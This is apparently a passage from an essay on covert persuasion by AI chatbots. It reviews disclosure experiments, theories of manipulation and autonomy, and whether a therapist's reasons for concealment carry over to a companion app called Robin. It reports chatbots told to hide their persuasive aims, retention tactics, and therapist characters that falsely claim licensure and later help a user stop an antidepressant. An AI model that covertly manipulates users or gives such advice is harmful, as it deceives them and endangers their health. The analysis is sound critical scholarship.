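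DISARM told users that the chatbot was manipulative, so its effect reflects both the information it gave and that judgment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice that consisted largely of the chatbot's own instructions. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. All participants knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw this label along with the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and the instruction to hide its goal.

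Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people given no notice and by 13.1 among those shown the AI label, a negligible difference. It rose by 6.3 among those shown the instructions. This group also argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than the group given no notice, so they didn't simply leave early.

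Disclosure halved the effect even though arguing for a policy with evidence is not harmful in the way that pushing someone toward reckless investments is. Much of that drop may have come from revealing the order to conceal the goal, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole disclosure at once and can't separate the effects of its parts. "This chatbot will argue for free school meals" is an ordinary notice, but adding that someone told the chatbot to keep quiet about this makes the campaign look dishonest. An operator that disclosed Robin's instructions in full would face the same problem, because they include an order never to mention them. An operator that dropped the order and disclosed the rest might lose less of the effect.

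However, half of the persuasive effect remained. People can still find arguments good when they know that someone is trying to change their minds and how.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

If hidden influence is much stronger than open influence, months with a covertly persuasive companion should be able to change someone's opinions considerably. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

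Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The twentyfold difference in persuasion can't be attributed to openness alone, because the covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and people who ask for recipes and help with emails may seldom mention it. The open conversation was entirely about that subject. A fair test of concealment would present the same arguments, in the same quantity, with and without an announcement. Velez and colleagues do show that persuasion can work well without being hidden, and that a covert instruction may achieve very little if the subject rarely comes up.

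Users of a companion app talk about their moods and their friends most evenings, and the chatbot can try to prolong each conversation when it is about to end. An instruction about loneliness or goodbyes would therefore have many more opportunities to apply than one about economic policy, so the small effect in this experiment is only mildly reassuring about companion apps.

### Knowing that it is an AI

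The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said afterward that they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

When people are unsure whether a person or an AI is writing, telling them can change how easily they are persuaded, but it does not always protect them. Geoff Tomaino and his colleagues told some participants that they were discussing a question, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI, and told others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote all the replies. As Tomaino (2026) recounts in *From People to Prompts*, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI either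 could not hold a real opinion or had a fixed one, so they saw little point in arguing with it. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, found that people were persuaded about as much whichever partner they believed they had.

Emotional support may lose more of its effect when people learn that a machine helped write it, as the Koko episode suggested. Any comfort Marta takes from Robin comes despite her knowing that it is an AI. But she might still feel less understood if she learned that Robin names a feeling first because its instructions require it to.

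### Does disclosure stop only the harmful techniques?

Open placebos still relieve symptoms and announced defaults still work, while DISARM's manipulative chatbot lost most of its influence after disclosure. These examples don't establish a general rule that disclosure disables harmful techniques and leaves helpful ones intact. If it did, operators could disclose everything, and users would lose only the techniques they were better off without.

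The studies differ in too many ways to support the rule. A patient who receives an open placebo hears that it might help, from someone who plainly hopes it will, whereas a DISARM user hears that the chatbot is applying pressure and may have a hidden motive. If the notices were swapped, the results might be quite different. Telling a patient "This pill contains nothing, and we are exploiting your wish to feel better" would be roughly accurate, but it would probably spoil the effect. Smith and colleagues also used only harmful aims, so their experiment can't show whether the same warning would have undermined a chatbot secretly encouraging people to save money or call a friend.

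Other results count against the rule directly. Disclosure reduced charitable donations in one nudge experiment and halved the effect of evidence-based arguments in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Harmful influence can also survive disclosure. Someone who knows that "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is a retention tactic may still want to hear what comes next, even if recognising the tactic weakens its pull.

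The apartment experiment is the best evidence for the rule, because the same disclosure reduced the choice of luxury extras but not environmental ones. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the result fits another explanation at least as well, which is that people go along with an influence they know about when they already want what it leads to. A technique that is good for someone could then still fail once disclosed if she doesn't share its aim. For example, a user who is content alone might ignore Robin's reminders once she understood them, even if she would be happier seeing more people. If this explanation is right, the necessity argument is strongest for help that the person hasn't asked for and might refuse.

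### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would vary the aim and the notice separately while keeping the model and the technique the same. Shen and colleagues have already built chatbots with harmful and prosocial aims, and DISARM provides a way to show notices. The notices for Robin's reminders might read as follows.

| Notice | When the aim is more contact with people | When the aim is longer sessions |
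|---|---|---|
| None | No text | No text |
| Description | "Robin may remind you of good times with others, to encourage you to see people." | "Robin may remind you of good times with others, to keep you chatting. Longer chats sell subscriptions." |
| Warning | "Robin is using emotional pressure to make you see people." | "Robin is using emotional pressure to keep you chatting." |

Another group would talk to Robin without any reminders, providing the baseline that DISARM lacked. If the helpful effect survived the description but not the warning, the problem would be the wording rather than disclosure itself. If even the description eliminated the effect, that would be the first good evidence for concealment. Asking participants beforehand whether they want to see other people more often would show whether disclosed techniques still work whenever they are good for users, or only when users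 share their aims.

The researchers would need to check that people had understood the notice, let them leave at any time, and follow them for weeks, since users may stop noticing a message they see every evening. They should count meetings with friends as well as ask about loneliness, because open placebos had little effect on objective measures. They would also need about 500 people in each group, roughly twice as many as in DISARM, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a notice reduces a technique's effect by a quarter of a standard deviation more for one aim than for the other.

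Participants in an experiment would have to agree in advance that the researchers might withhold something, which would put even those not told about the technique on guard. Marta had no such warning when she installed the app, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much a hidden technique can affect her.

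## Does steering someone by a hidden method violate their autonomy?

Experiments on whether a technique still works after it is disclosed can't show whether anyone had the right to hide it. Philosophers have debated that question mostly through cases involving two or three people, and three such cases are enough to distinguish the main theories.

Ruth trained as a helpline volunteer years ago. When her friend Colin talks about his divorce, she uses reflective listening, repeating the gist of what he says and naming the feeling she hears in it. She doesn't mention that this is a method. Colin talks for longer than he meant to and goes home calmer.

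Bridget sees a therapist because she worries all day. He tells her to worry for half an hour at six every evening, but he doesn't say why. The instruction is a paradoxical intervention. He expects her to find worrying on command so ridiculous that she rebels and stops.

In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her things like "your mother and I will be sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip.

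Many people would object more to Mike's behaviour than to Ruth's, even though Mike hides nothing and Ruth, like the therapist, hides something. This is a difficulty for the view that hiding something is what makes an influence manipulative.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) is the best-known defence of that view. It defines manipulation as intentionally imposing a hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators usually do this by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as insecurity or a habit of following the crowd. Tailoring the influence more closely to one person's weaknesses makes it more worrying, but strictly speaking, hiddenness is the only necessary condition for manipulation.

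Susser and colleagues think hidden influence damages both your competence to deliberate and your ability to endorse a decision as your own. If you know that a friend wants you to stay for another drink, you can weigh his wish, and discount or resist it. If you don't know, his plan still affects your decision, but you can't take it into account, and the reasons you later give for what you did will be incomplete.

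Susser and colleagues illustrate the point with two groups of friends. You love martinis but ought not to drink. The first group keeps putting the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. The second group knows that you worry about your weight and shares articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober and never learn of the plan. In their view, only the second group manipulated you, even though it steered you toward a decision you yourself thought was better.

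Ruth's case depends on how much of an influence has to be visible, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that nobody can say how much. For example, must a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology of disgust? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why something is in front of them, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. Smokers correctly guess that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, their guess would be wrong. Colin correctly assumes that Ruth is trying to understand him. If she were drawing him out to learn whether he plans to sell the house, the same sentences would be manipulative.

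Bridget naturally assumes that the therapist wants her to do what he has asked, but he hopes she won't. On this theory he manipulates her, but that doesn't settle whether he should have done it. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three philosophers write that a greater benefit may justify the harm of manipulation.

Mike's case is the hardest for the theory to explain. Susser and colleagues say that a guilt trip the person knows about is coercion if she can't resist it, and that if she can, she has simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits Janice well. Mike didn't take away her other options, and calling his fear a bad reason leaves out the weekend he spent making her feel guilty. The shorter paper suggests that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden guilt-tripping, but Mike doesn't seem to have tried to hide anything.

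### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2021) rejects the hidden-influence theory, partly because of guilt trips. Klenk also uses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he openly hopes she will relapse. This certainly looks like manipulation, even though he hides none of it.

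Klenk also denies that hiding an influence is enough to make it manipulative. A nurse who assists at your operation influences you without your noticing, but she doesn't manipulate you. This example is a weak objection to Susser and colleagues, who count influence as manipulation only if the manipulator intends to hide it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether it occurs can depend on luck. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would not be manipulating him if the buyer happened to see through it. Klenk thinks this view wrongly suggests that victims are at fault for failing to notice, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the people who manipulate it. Susser and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would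 expect to succeed, and they recommend judging the practice. The salesman's appeal can therefore count as a manipulative practice even if the buyer sees through it.

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows her any reasons she may have for it. The manipulator may still care a good deal about her. A parent who turns putting on a coat into a game knows that the child has an excellent reason to wear one, but the game doesn't reveal it. By Klenk's definition, this is manipulation, though he suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

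On this account, whether Ruth is manipulating Colin depends on why she repeats things back to him, not on whether she tells him she's doing it. She isn't manipulating him if she does it because it helps him work out what he thinks, but she is if she would do it just as readily when it only made him fonder of her. The therapist is counting on Bridget to rebel, so his method may stop her worrying without showing her any reason to stop. He could instead give her the same instruction so that she finds out for herself that she can put off worrying until six. The exercise would then teach her something true, and it wouldn't be manipulative even if he never explained it.

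Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator, but the case is less clear than he suggests. Janice's parents' fear is a reason of sorts for her to stay at home, and she might want to know about it. If Mike had mentioned it once, he would have revealed that reason to her. But he repeated it all weekend, when she already knew, which suggests that he was by then saying whatever would get her to stay.

The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. He admits that a great deal of ordinary selling is careless in his sense, and therefore manipulative. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is bad by definition. So someone who has shown that an influence is manipulative in his sense still has to make most of the moral argument.

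### Manipulation as causing a mistake

Neither theory depends on the state of mind that the influence produces. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something we have reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of them away from its ideal.

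If Ruth says that Colin sounds sad and he is sad, she has not manipulated him. She would manipulate him if she kept suggesting that he was furious with his wife until he became furious. Reflective listening leaves some room for this, because a confused person may accept whatever name someone offers for his feeling. Bridget's therapist manipulates her because he gives her a false belief about what he wants, even if she ends up with fewer groundless worries.

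Whether Mike manipulated Janice depends on whose standard applies. In Noggle's original version, Mike manipulates her only if he himself regards the emotion as inappropriate, and he sincerely thinks that she should feel guilty. Others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, which requires deciding how much an adult owes to her parents' peace of mind. Under that standard, two people could agree about everything that happened that weekend and still disagree about whether Mike manipulated his daughter.

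According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has since widened his account to treat manipulation as inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. On this account, if Janice believed to the end that she should go, and cancelled only because she couldn't bear another hour of it, then Mike did manipulate her. Other philosophers reach the same verdict more directly, by treating some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see how upset he will be if the patient refuses a drug.

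The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation.

| Theory | Ruth's silent method | The unexplained worry task | Mike's open guilt trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if her purpose is the one Colin assumes | Yes | No |
| Carelessness | No, if she chose it to help him see his reasons | Yes, if it relies on defiance | Yes, according to Klenk |
| Faulty mental states | No, if the feelings she names are really his | Yes, because of the false belief | Depends on whether guilt is appropriate, and by whose standard |
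| Pressure | No | No, unless she fears displeasing him | Yes |

None of these theories implies that Ruth manipulates Colin merely by keeping quiet about her training. The therapist's conduct is harder to defend, and the necessity argument weakens his defence further. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Alan Strudler, who describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". A therapist who says that the task would fail if Bridget understood it is admitting that his method fits this description. If the task would work equally well once he had explained it, the description no longer fits, but he loses his excuse for secrecy.

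### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation undermines autonomy by definition. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that the connection is common but not necessary, so we have to look at each case of manipulation to see whether it undermines autonomy.

To show this, Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from convention. It reminds a user named Cordula of her goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped them, and invites her to revise them. She eventually drops several old friends, whom she now sees only as a convention, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of this on reflection. She can examine her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she responds to reasons for and against what she does, so she is autonomous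 on two leading philosophical accounts. Yet Klenk and Hancock have a nagging sense that the app has manipulated her.

The example is not very convincing, because Breakthrough seems to do openly what Cordula asked of it. One could easily think that she let it influence her too much, but not that it manipulated her. The calorie articles support Klenk and Hancock better. You already believed that you shouldn't drink, the articles were presumably accurate, and you could endorse staying sober for the reasons they gave. By most ordinary standards you acted autonomously, even though you didn't know that your friends had put the articles there for you.

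Susser and colleagues think this missing knowledge matters because people value making a choice as well as getting a good result. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. This explains well why we would resent a decorator who took over, but the friends with the articles didn't take over. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulation leaves its victim to make up her own mind, and usually depends on her doing so. The encyclopedia suggests the reply that someone with false beliefs is less able to achieve the goals she has chosen. That reply applies better to a swindle than to Bridget, who wants to worry less and may well succeed.

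If Klenk and Hancock are right, anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence of it. They propose studying which experiences make people feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. But feelings seem a poor guide to hidden influence, because people who don't know about it have no reason to feel less free, and people who discover a harmless influence may still feel betrayed.

Behaviour would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether people can say what influenced them, whether they still respond to good opposing reasons, and whether they change their minds once they learn about the method. The DISARM experiment offers some evidence on the last question, since the chatbot influenced people much less when they could see its tactics. That test is imperfect, because some people may reverse a sound decision out of annoyance.

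A loss of autonomy may also take time to appear. Klenk (2025) warns in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves. A therapist could have a similar effect. If Bridget stops worrying without finding out why, she may have to go back to him the next time she worries.

### Agreeing in advance

A person who hides a method can admit that it is manipulative and still argue that he was entitled to use it, perhaps because the other person agreed to it beforehand. Foreman's requirement of consent for paradoxical interventions can be read as requiring this kind of prior consent, given in general terms.

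People sometimes agree, with good reason, to have information withheld from them. A patient who joins a drug trial agrees not to know whether she is taking the drug or a placebo. Buss argues that even people who value their autonomy wouldn't refuse all manipulation, because courtship involves a good deal of it and few of them would want to give up courtship.

General consent covers very little. The patient in the trial knows exactly what the researchers are hiding, why, and roughly for how long, and an independent committee can usually stop the trial if it goes wrong. Bridget may have agreed to tasks that seem odd, but that doesn't mean she agreed to a therapist who relies on her contrariness, and she might have objected if he had put it that way. The therapist can make her consent more meaningful by telling her more, but the more he tells her, the less he can keep hidden.

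Bridget also can't easily withdraw. A client who dislikes an open technique can say so while it is being used, but Bridget doesn't know the technique is being used on her, so in practice she can only leave altogether or wait.

Finally, a client's consent counts for less if her therapist manipulated her into giving it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, and a therapist might spend three sessions making a client trust him before he asks for permission to keep secrets. Advance consent is most convincing when the client gives it before any manipulation begins, knows what kind of thing will be hidden from her, and has a date when she will be told what it was.

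### Approving afterwards

Suppose Bridget's worrying decreases within six weeks. The therapist then explains the task, and she laughs and thanks him. She may seem to be the best judge of whether he wronged her.

Her gratitude is good evidence that he was right to use the technique only if the technique didn't produce it. The worry task probably didn't change her standards much. She wanted to worry less before she met him, and she can tell that she now does. But suppose he had instead secretly tried to make her see him as wise and indispensable. She would complain if he had failed, but if he had succeeded, she would think that such a wise man must have had his reasons. The better such a technique works, the more she approves of it, so her approval can't show that he was right to use it.

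Klenk and Hancock describe a regress that makes this worse. Whenever someone endorses what she did, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on. She could have been manipulated at any step. They use this to show that a person can endorse her actions and still be a victim of manipulation. The same problem arises for anyone who defends manipulation by citing the victim's later thanks.

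A person's later approval can sometimes count. Klenk and Hancock themselves point out that requiring untainted grounds at every earlier stage would set the bar for autonomous action much too high. Most of us are also grateful to teachers who changed our standards. It is more useful to ask whether the technique could have changed the attitudes with which the person now judges it, as techniques that increase trust, affection or dependence plainly could.

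Approval can also mislead because the people who object may have left. If the therapist sets the task for 100 clients, 40 may leave in annoyance and 54 of the other 60 may thank him. He will then remember a 90% success rate, although only 54% of the people he tried it on approved. Those who approve may also be pleased with the result without having thought much about the method.

Besides, the therapist has to act before he knows whether Bridget will thank him, so he relies on a prediction. The obvious way to test it is to describe this sort of task to her beforehand and ask whether she would mind, but then he is asking for her consent after all.

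### Being willing to defend it openly

The publicity test requires someone who influences others to be willing to defend that influence to them openly, but it doesn't require anyone's agreement. The best-known versions of the test differ in what they apply to and in who has to be convinced.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that principles of justice must be public. He held that people choosing a society's basic rules should choose rules that everyone can know about, and shouldn't adopt any that work only if most people are ignorant of them. This condition applies to institutions, so it covers a therapist's remark to one client only by analogy.

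In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok applied a test of publicity to individual lies, asking whether a lie could be justified to a public of reasonable people, including those lied to. She was worried about bias, because liars tend to overrate their own motives and underrate the damage, and consulting colleagues who share their outlook may only reinforce this. By Bok's test, then, a therapist who consults three other strategic therapists about Bridget has not done enough.

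In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow a rule from Rawls that forbids a government to choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They recommend the rule to private firms too.

An attraction of the test is that it allows some secrets. Police can defend the use of unmarked cars without saying where the cars are. Similarly, a therapist could tell all his clients that he sometimes sets unexplained tasks, and defend the practice to anyone who asks, without discussing a particular task.

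But someone can be willing to defend a method without disclosing it. If Bridget doesn't know there is anything to ask about, she never hears the defence and can't reply to it. Willingness also depends heavily on temperament. An enthusiast will defend almost anything, while a shy person may dread explaining a harmless method. Bok avoids some of this by asking whether reasonable people would accept the defence, but then someone has to decide who is reasonable, and a few clients may hate a method that most would accept.

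Mike shows another limit of the test of willingness. He passes easily, since he has been defending himself to Janice all weekend, but his openness made his influence only easier to recognise, not easier to bear. Thaler and Sunstein also see a limit, doubting that a government could make subliminal advertising acceptable by announcing it, even for a good cause, because citizens can't monitor messages they can't perceive. The test is therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. A therapist who would be embarrassed to explain a technique to his client should probably find out why before he uses it.

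### The best case for helpful concealment

The consequentialist case is weakest when it rests on the idea that influence is unavoidable, because that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. The argument is that a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and so might as well choose the order that helps. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

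A better version counts every harm, including the loss of trust that Barsky warned about, the chance that the therapist is wrong about what is good for Bridget, and the risk that she will need him again. It also allows concealment only when no open method would work nearly as well. A consequentialist can accept all of this and still hold that concealment will sometimes lead to a better outcome. In such a case, a therapist who insists on explaining his method leaves Bridget with years of worry that he could have spared her, and she seems to have little reason to be grateful for his honesty.

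Steering someone by a hidden method can support their autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. Anyone who cares about her autonomy has a reason to hope the tactic works. Shlomo Cohen, whose book the encyclopedia discusses, adds that ordinary social life depends on small unannounced influences, such as putting a nervous guest at ease, and that giving them all up would mostly make us ruder.

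Those who think concealment wrongs people even when it helps them can accept nearly all of this. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator takes over another person's ability to respond to reasons and uses it for his own plan. This is true even if the plan is to get her something she wants, because he has still decided for her whether and how she will pursue it. On more moderate versions of this view, a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong, but the wrong remains, which is why the friend should still prefer an honest conversation if it would work equally well.

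Consequentialists can explain that preference too, since honest conversations carry no risk of discovery. To separate the explanations, we have to imagine a concealment that is certain to help and certain never to be discovered. Many people feel that something would still be wrong with it. That feeling deserves some weight, but perhaps not much, because nobody has ever been sure that a secret would stay hidden, and our reactions to the imaginary case may come from habits we learned in ordinary ones.

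The objection is more persuasive when it rests on what people owe each other. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A nervous guest hardly expects his host to explain his methods, but Bridget went to a professional for help with her mind, so she could reasonably expect him to tell her what he was doing to it, or at least that he was withholding something.

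Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself and wrongs someone only by infringing some other right. One candidate is the right against mental interference proposed in *Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026), which protects people from actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Ruth's questions probably don't infringe this right, because they help Colin to think. The worry task might, because it works through Bridget's urge to defy an instruction, which has little to do with whether her worries are justified. Such a right would explain how the therapist could both help Bridget and wrong her, as a surgeon does if he cures a patient with an operation she never agreed to.

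### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of these disputes would end if people knew more. The factual questions include whether the worry task fails once Bridget understands it, how often it makes clients worse, how many would have agreed to it beforehand, and whether those who thank the therapist would also approve of the method if it had been used on someone else. What the therapist was trying to achieve is also a factual question, though only he may know the answer. Susser and colleagues' disagreement with Klenk and Hancock is partly factual too, since it concerns how often hidden influence leaves people unable to act on reasons they accept.

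The disagreement is also partly about what "manipulative" means. Once we know that Mike hid nothing and wore his daughter down, it matters little whether we call him that.

More research on worry wouldn't settle the disagreement about values, which is over whether a person has a claim to know how others are steering her, apart from any good or harm that comes of it, and how much benefit it takes to override that claim. The therapist and his critic could agree that the task works only in secret and that Bridget is better off for it, and still disagree about whether he wronged her.

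## Do a therapist's reasons for concealment hold for a companion AI?

Bridget's therapist set her a task without telling her its purpose, but he was treating the worry she had come to him about, and he would see her again the following week. Marta installed an app because she wanted someone to talk to. Therapists have defended concealment only under certain conditions, and Robin's operator must meet the same conditions to use their defence.

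### Agreement and a goal

Foreman requires consent before a therapist uses paradox, and a client who is asked for it has already agreed to treatment. Marta has agreed only to conversation. Dinner guests who learned that their host had been practising therapy on them could fairly object that they had come for dinner, even if they went home happier.

Characters that call themselves therapists come closer to meeting this condition. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one on Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor and had held more than 40 million conversations. People who choose such a character presumably want something like therapy, but they get conflicting information about what it is. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the platform's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters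 for *No license required*, a report for the consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One character falsely claimed to be licensed, while a notice under the text box told users to treat everything it wrote as fiction. It is hard to find real consent to treatment here, because users have agreed either to see a licensed therapist who doesn't exist or, if they believe the notice, to take part in a story about therapy.

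Bridget had also told her therapist what she wanted, so he was working toward her own goal and she could judge whether he was achieving it. Marta has named no goal. An operator might reply that people often can't put their needs into words and that software can infer them. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that attempts this. It observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred their motives, and proposed ways to help. For instance, a student who has a chatbot do her homework may want to learn the subject but have too many other commitments. The participants rated the proposals based on these inferences as better at meeting their underlying needs.

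Unlike Marta, though, they could read each proposal and reject it. An inferred goal is worth suggesting to someone, but acting on it without telling her is questionable. If Robin asked Marta whether she would like to see more people, she could say yes, or explain that she had moved to the city to get away from certain people.

### Need and benefit

Foreman reserves paradox for resistant clients and prefers other techniques where possible. An operator that followed his rule would first tell users about Robin's reminders, and hide them only if the open version failed. Hardly anyone has compared open and hidden versions of a technique in a helpful chatbot, so an operator that claims to need secrecy has little evidence for it.

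Many people do need help that they aren't getting. *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that mental health professionals treat only 33% of people with depression in high-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. Fear of stigma keeps some people away, and several studies suggest that people will tell software things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. In one small trial, college students with mild symptoms used the therapy chatbot Woebot for two weeks, and their depression improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than it did in students who received a self-help book.

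These are good reasons to offer chatbots, but they have little bearing on whether to hide what the chatbots do. Secrecy helps a person on a waiting list only if the technique depends on it. She may have a stronger claim to an explanation than Bridget does, because she can't easily go elsewhere if the method doesn't suit her.

The technique must also be used for the client's benefit, not the provider's. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (2009), they write that it would be unethical to use it to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get people to agree to take part in research. Therapists can profit from influence too, but Bridget knows that her therapist charges by the session, and she can take that into account when he recommends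 ten more. Marta has no way to connect a question about her pottery class with the end of her trial on Tuesday.

Some commercial influence on the therapist characters was easy to see. After the conversations that Hengesbach and Winters describe, Character.AI sent emails saying "Therapy bot sent you a message". The inbox preview showed a snippet of the message, but the email contained only a button linking back to the chat. A human therapist might also write between sessions, but probably to confirm an appointment or ask how the client was.

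A technique that benefits both the user and the operator, as naming Marta's feelings may do, is harder to judge. One test is whether the operator would keep using it if their interests conflicted. Suppose naming feelings cheered people up so quickly that they logged off after five minutes. An operator that would drop the technique in that case is using it mainly to get longer sessions.

Good intentions don't guarantee a benefit either. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports an audit of 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risk was highest when behaviour that would otherwise be supportive reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, a chatbot might kindly reassure an anxious man each time he asks whether he locked his front door, when he needs to stop constantly checking.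 Newer models did better, but concerning behaviour was still widespread.

### Supervision, follow-up and a licence

Barsky wants a therapist to ask colleagues whether a hidden directive is reasonable. An operator can ask a psychologist to review Robin's instructions, but the psychologist would approve them without knowing what replies they will produce.

Iftikhar and colleagues found that chatbots committed 15 kinds of ethical violation even when carefully prompted to follow the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors trained in the therapy wrote prompts, tried them on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to messages from real clients' transcripts. The chatbots lectured clients, applied the same textbook ideas to very different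 problems, agreed with harmful beliefs and sometimes blamed clients for their own distress.

The study tested models that are now old, the newest from 2024, and it doesn't establish how often each violation occurs or whether human counsellors would have done better with the same clients. A more recent study tested one of these weaknesses by scoring a chatbot's therapy sessions on the scale researchers use for human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot showed a great deal of empathy but had trouble fitting its techniques to the person.

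Human therapists can have the same trouble when they follow a script too closely. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial in which the manual told therapists to end a session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About a third weren't, and their commitment to giving up drugs fell back to zero as soon as the planning began. A skilled therapist would have noticed and stopped. Robin's instruction to end on a question that invites a long answer is the same sort of rule, since it applies even on evenings when Marta may just want to go to bed.

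Instructions that work at the start of a conversation can also fail as it gets longer. In the Hengesbach and Winters test, one researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant and their psychiatrist. When the user first talked of stopping the medication, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether they had told their doctor. About fifty messages later, it gave them a week-by-week schedule for cutting the dose. When the user mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was good for them, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A psychiatrist character also ended up helping the user come off the drug. The test doesn't measure how common such failures are, because one tester pushed in one direction and had only a single conversation with each character. But someone who checked only the first fifty messages could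 have approved a character that went on to give dangerous advice.

In principle, an operator could supervise Robin more closely than anyone supervises a therapist. A therapist's supervisor often has only the therapist's own account of a session, while the operator has a full transcript and can use software to review it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and chatbots. The model's labels matched those of two researchers roughly as well as the researchers' labels matched each other. But it missed around two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, so an operator would still need people to read some of the transcripts. Users might also dislike this much supervision unless they had agreed to it.

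Bridget's therapist can ask her next week how the task went, and change course if she is worrying more. By contrast, Chu and colleagues found that a chatbot followed up less over time. In one of their data sets, 110 people talked each week for four weeks to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which remembered earlier sessions. Over that time, it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and became more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere than to challenge what they had said. The change may be partly benign, since a chatbot that remembers someone has less to ask. The model is also well out of date. Still, an operator can't assume that a longer relationship brings better follow-up.

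Researchers who hide a chatbot's aim accept stricter conditions than companion operators do. In a study by Shen and colleagues, participants exchanged at most ten messages with a chatbot that might have a hidden aim. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers obtained consent to take part, kept to fairly mild topics, and told everyone about the aim at the end. Marta may talk to Robin for a year, and nobody has planned to tell her what it was doing.

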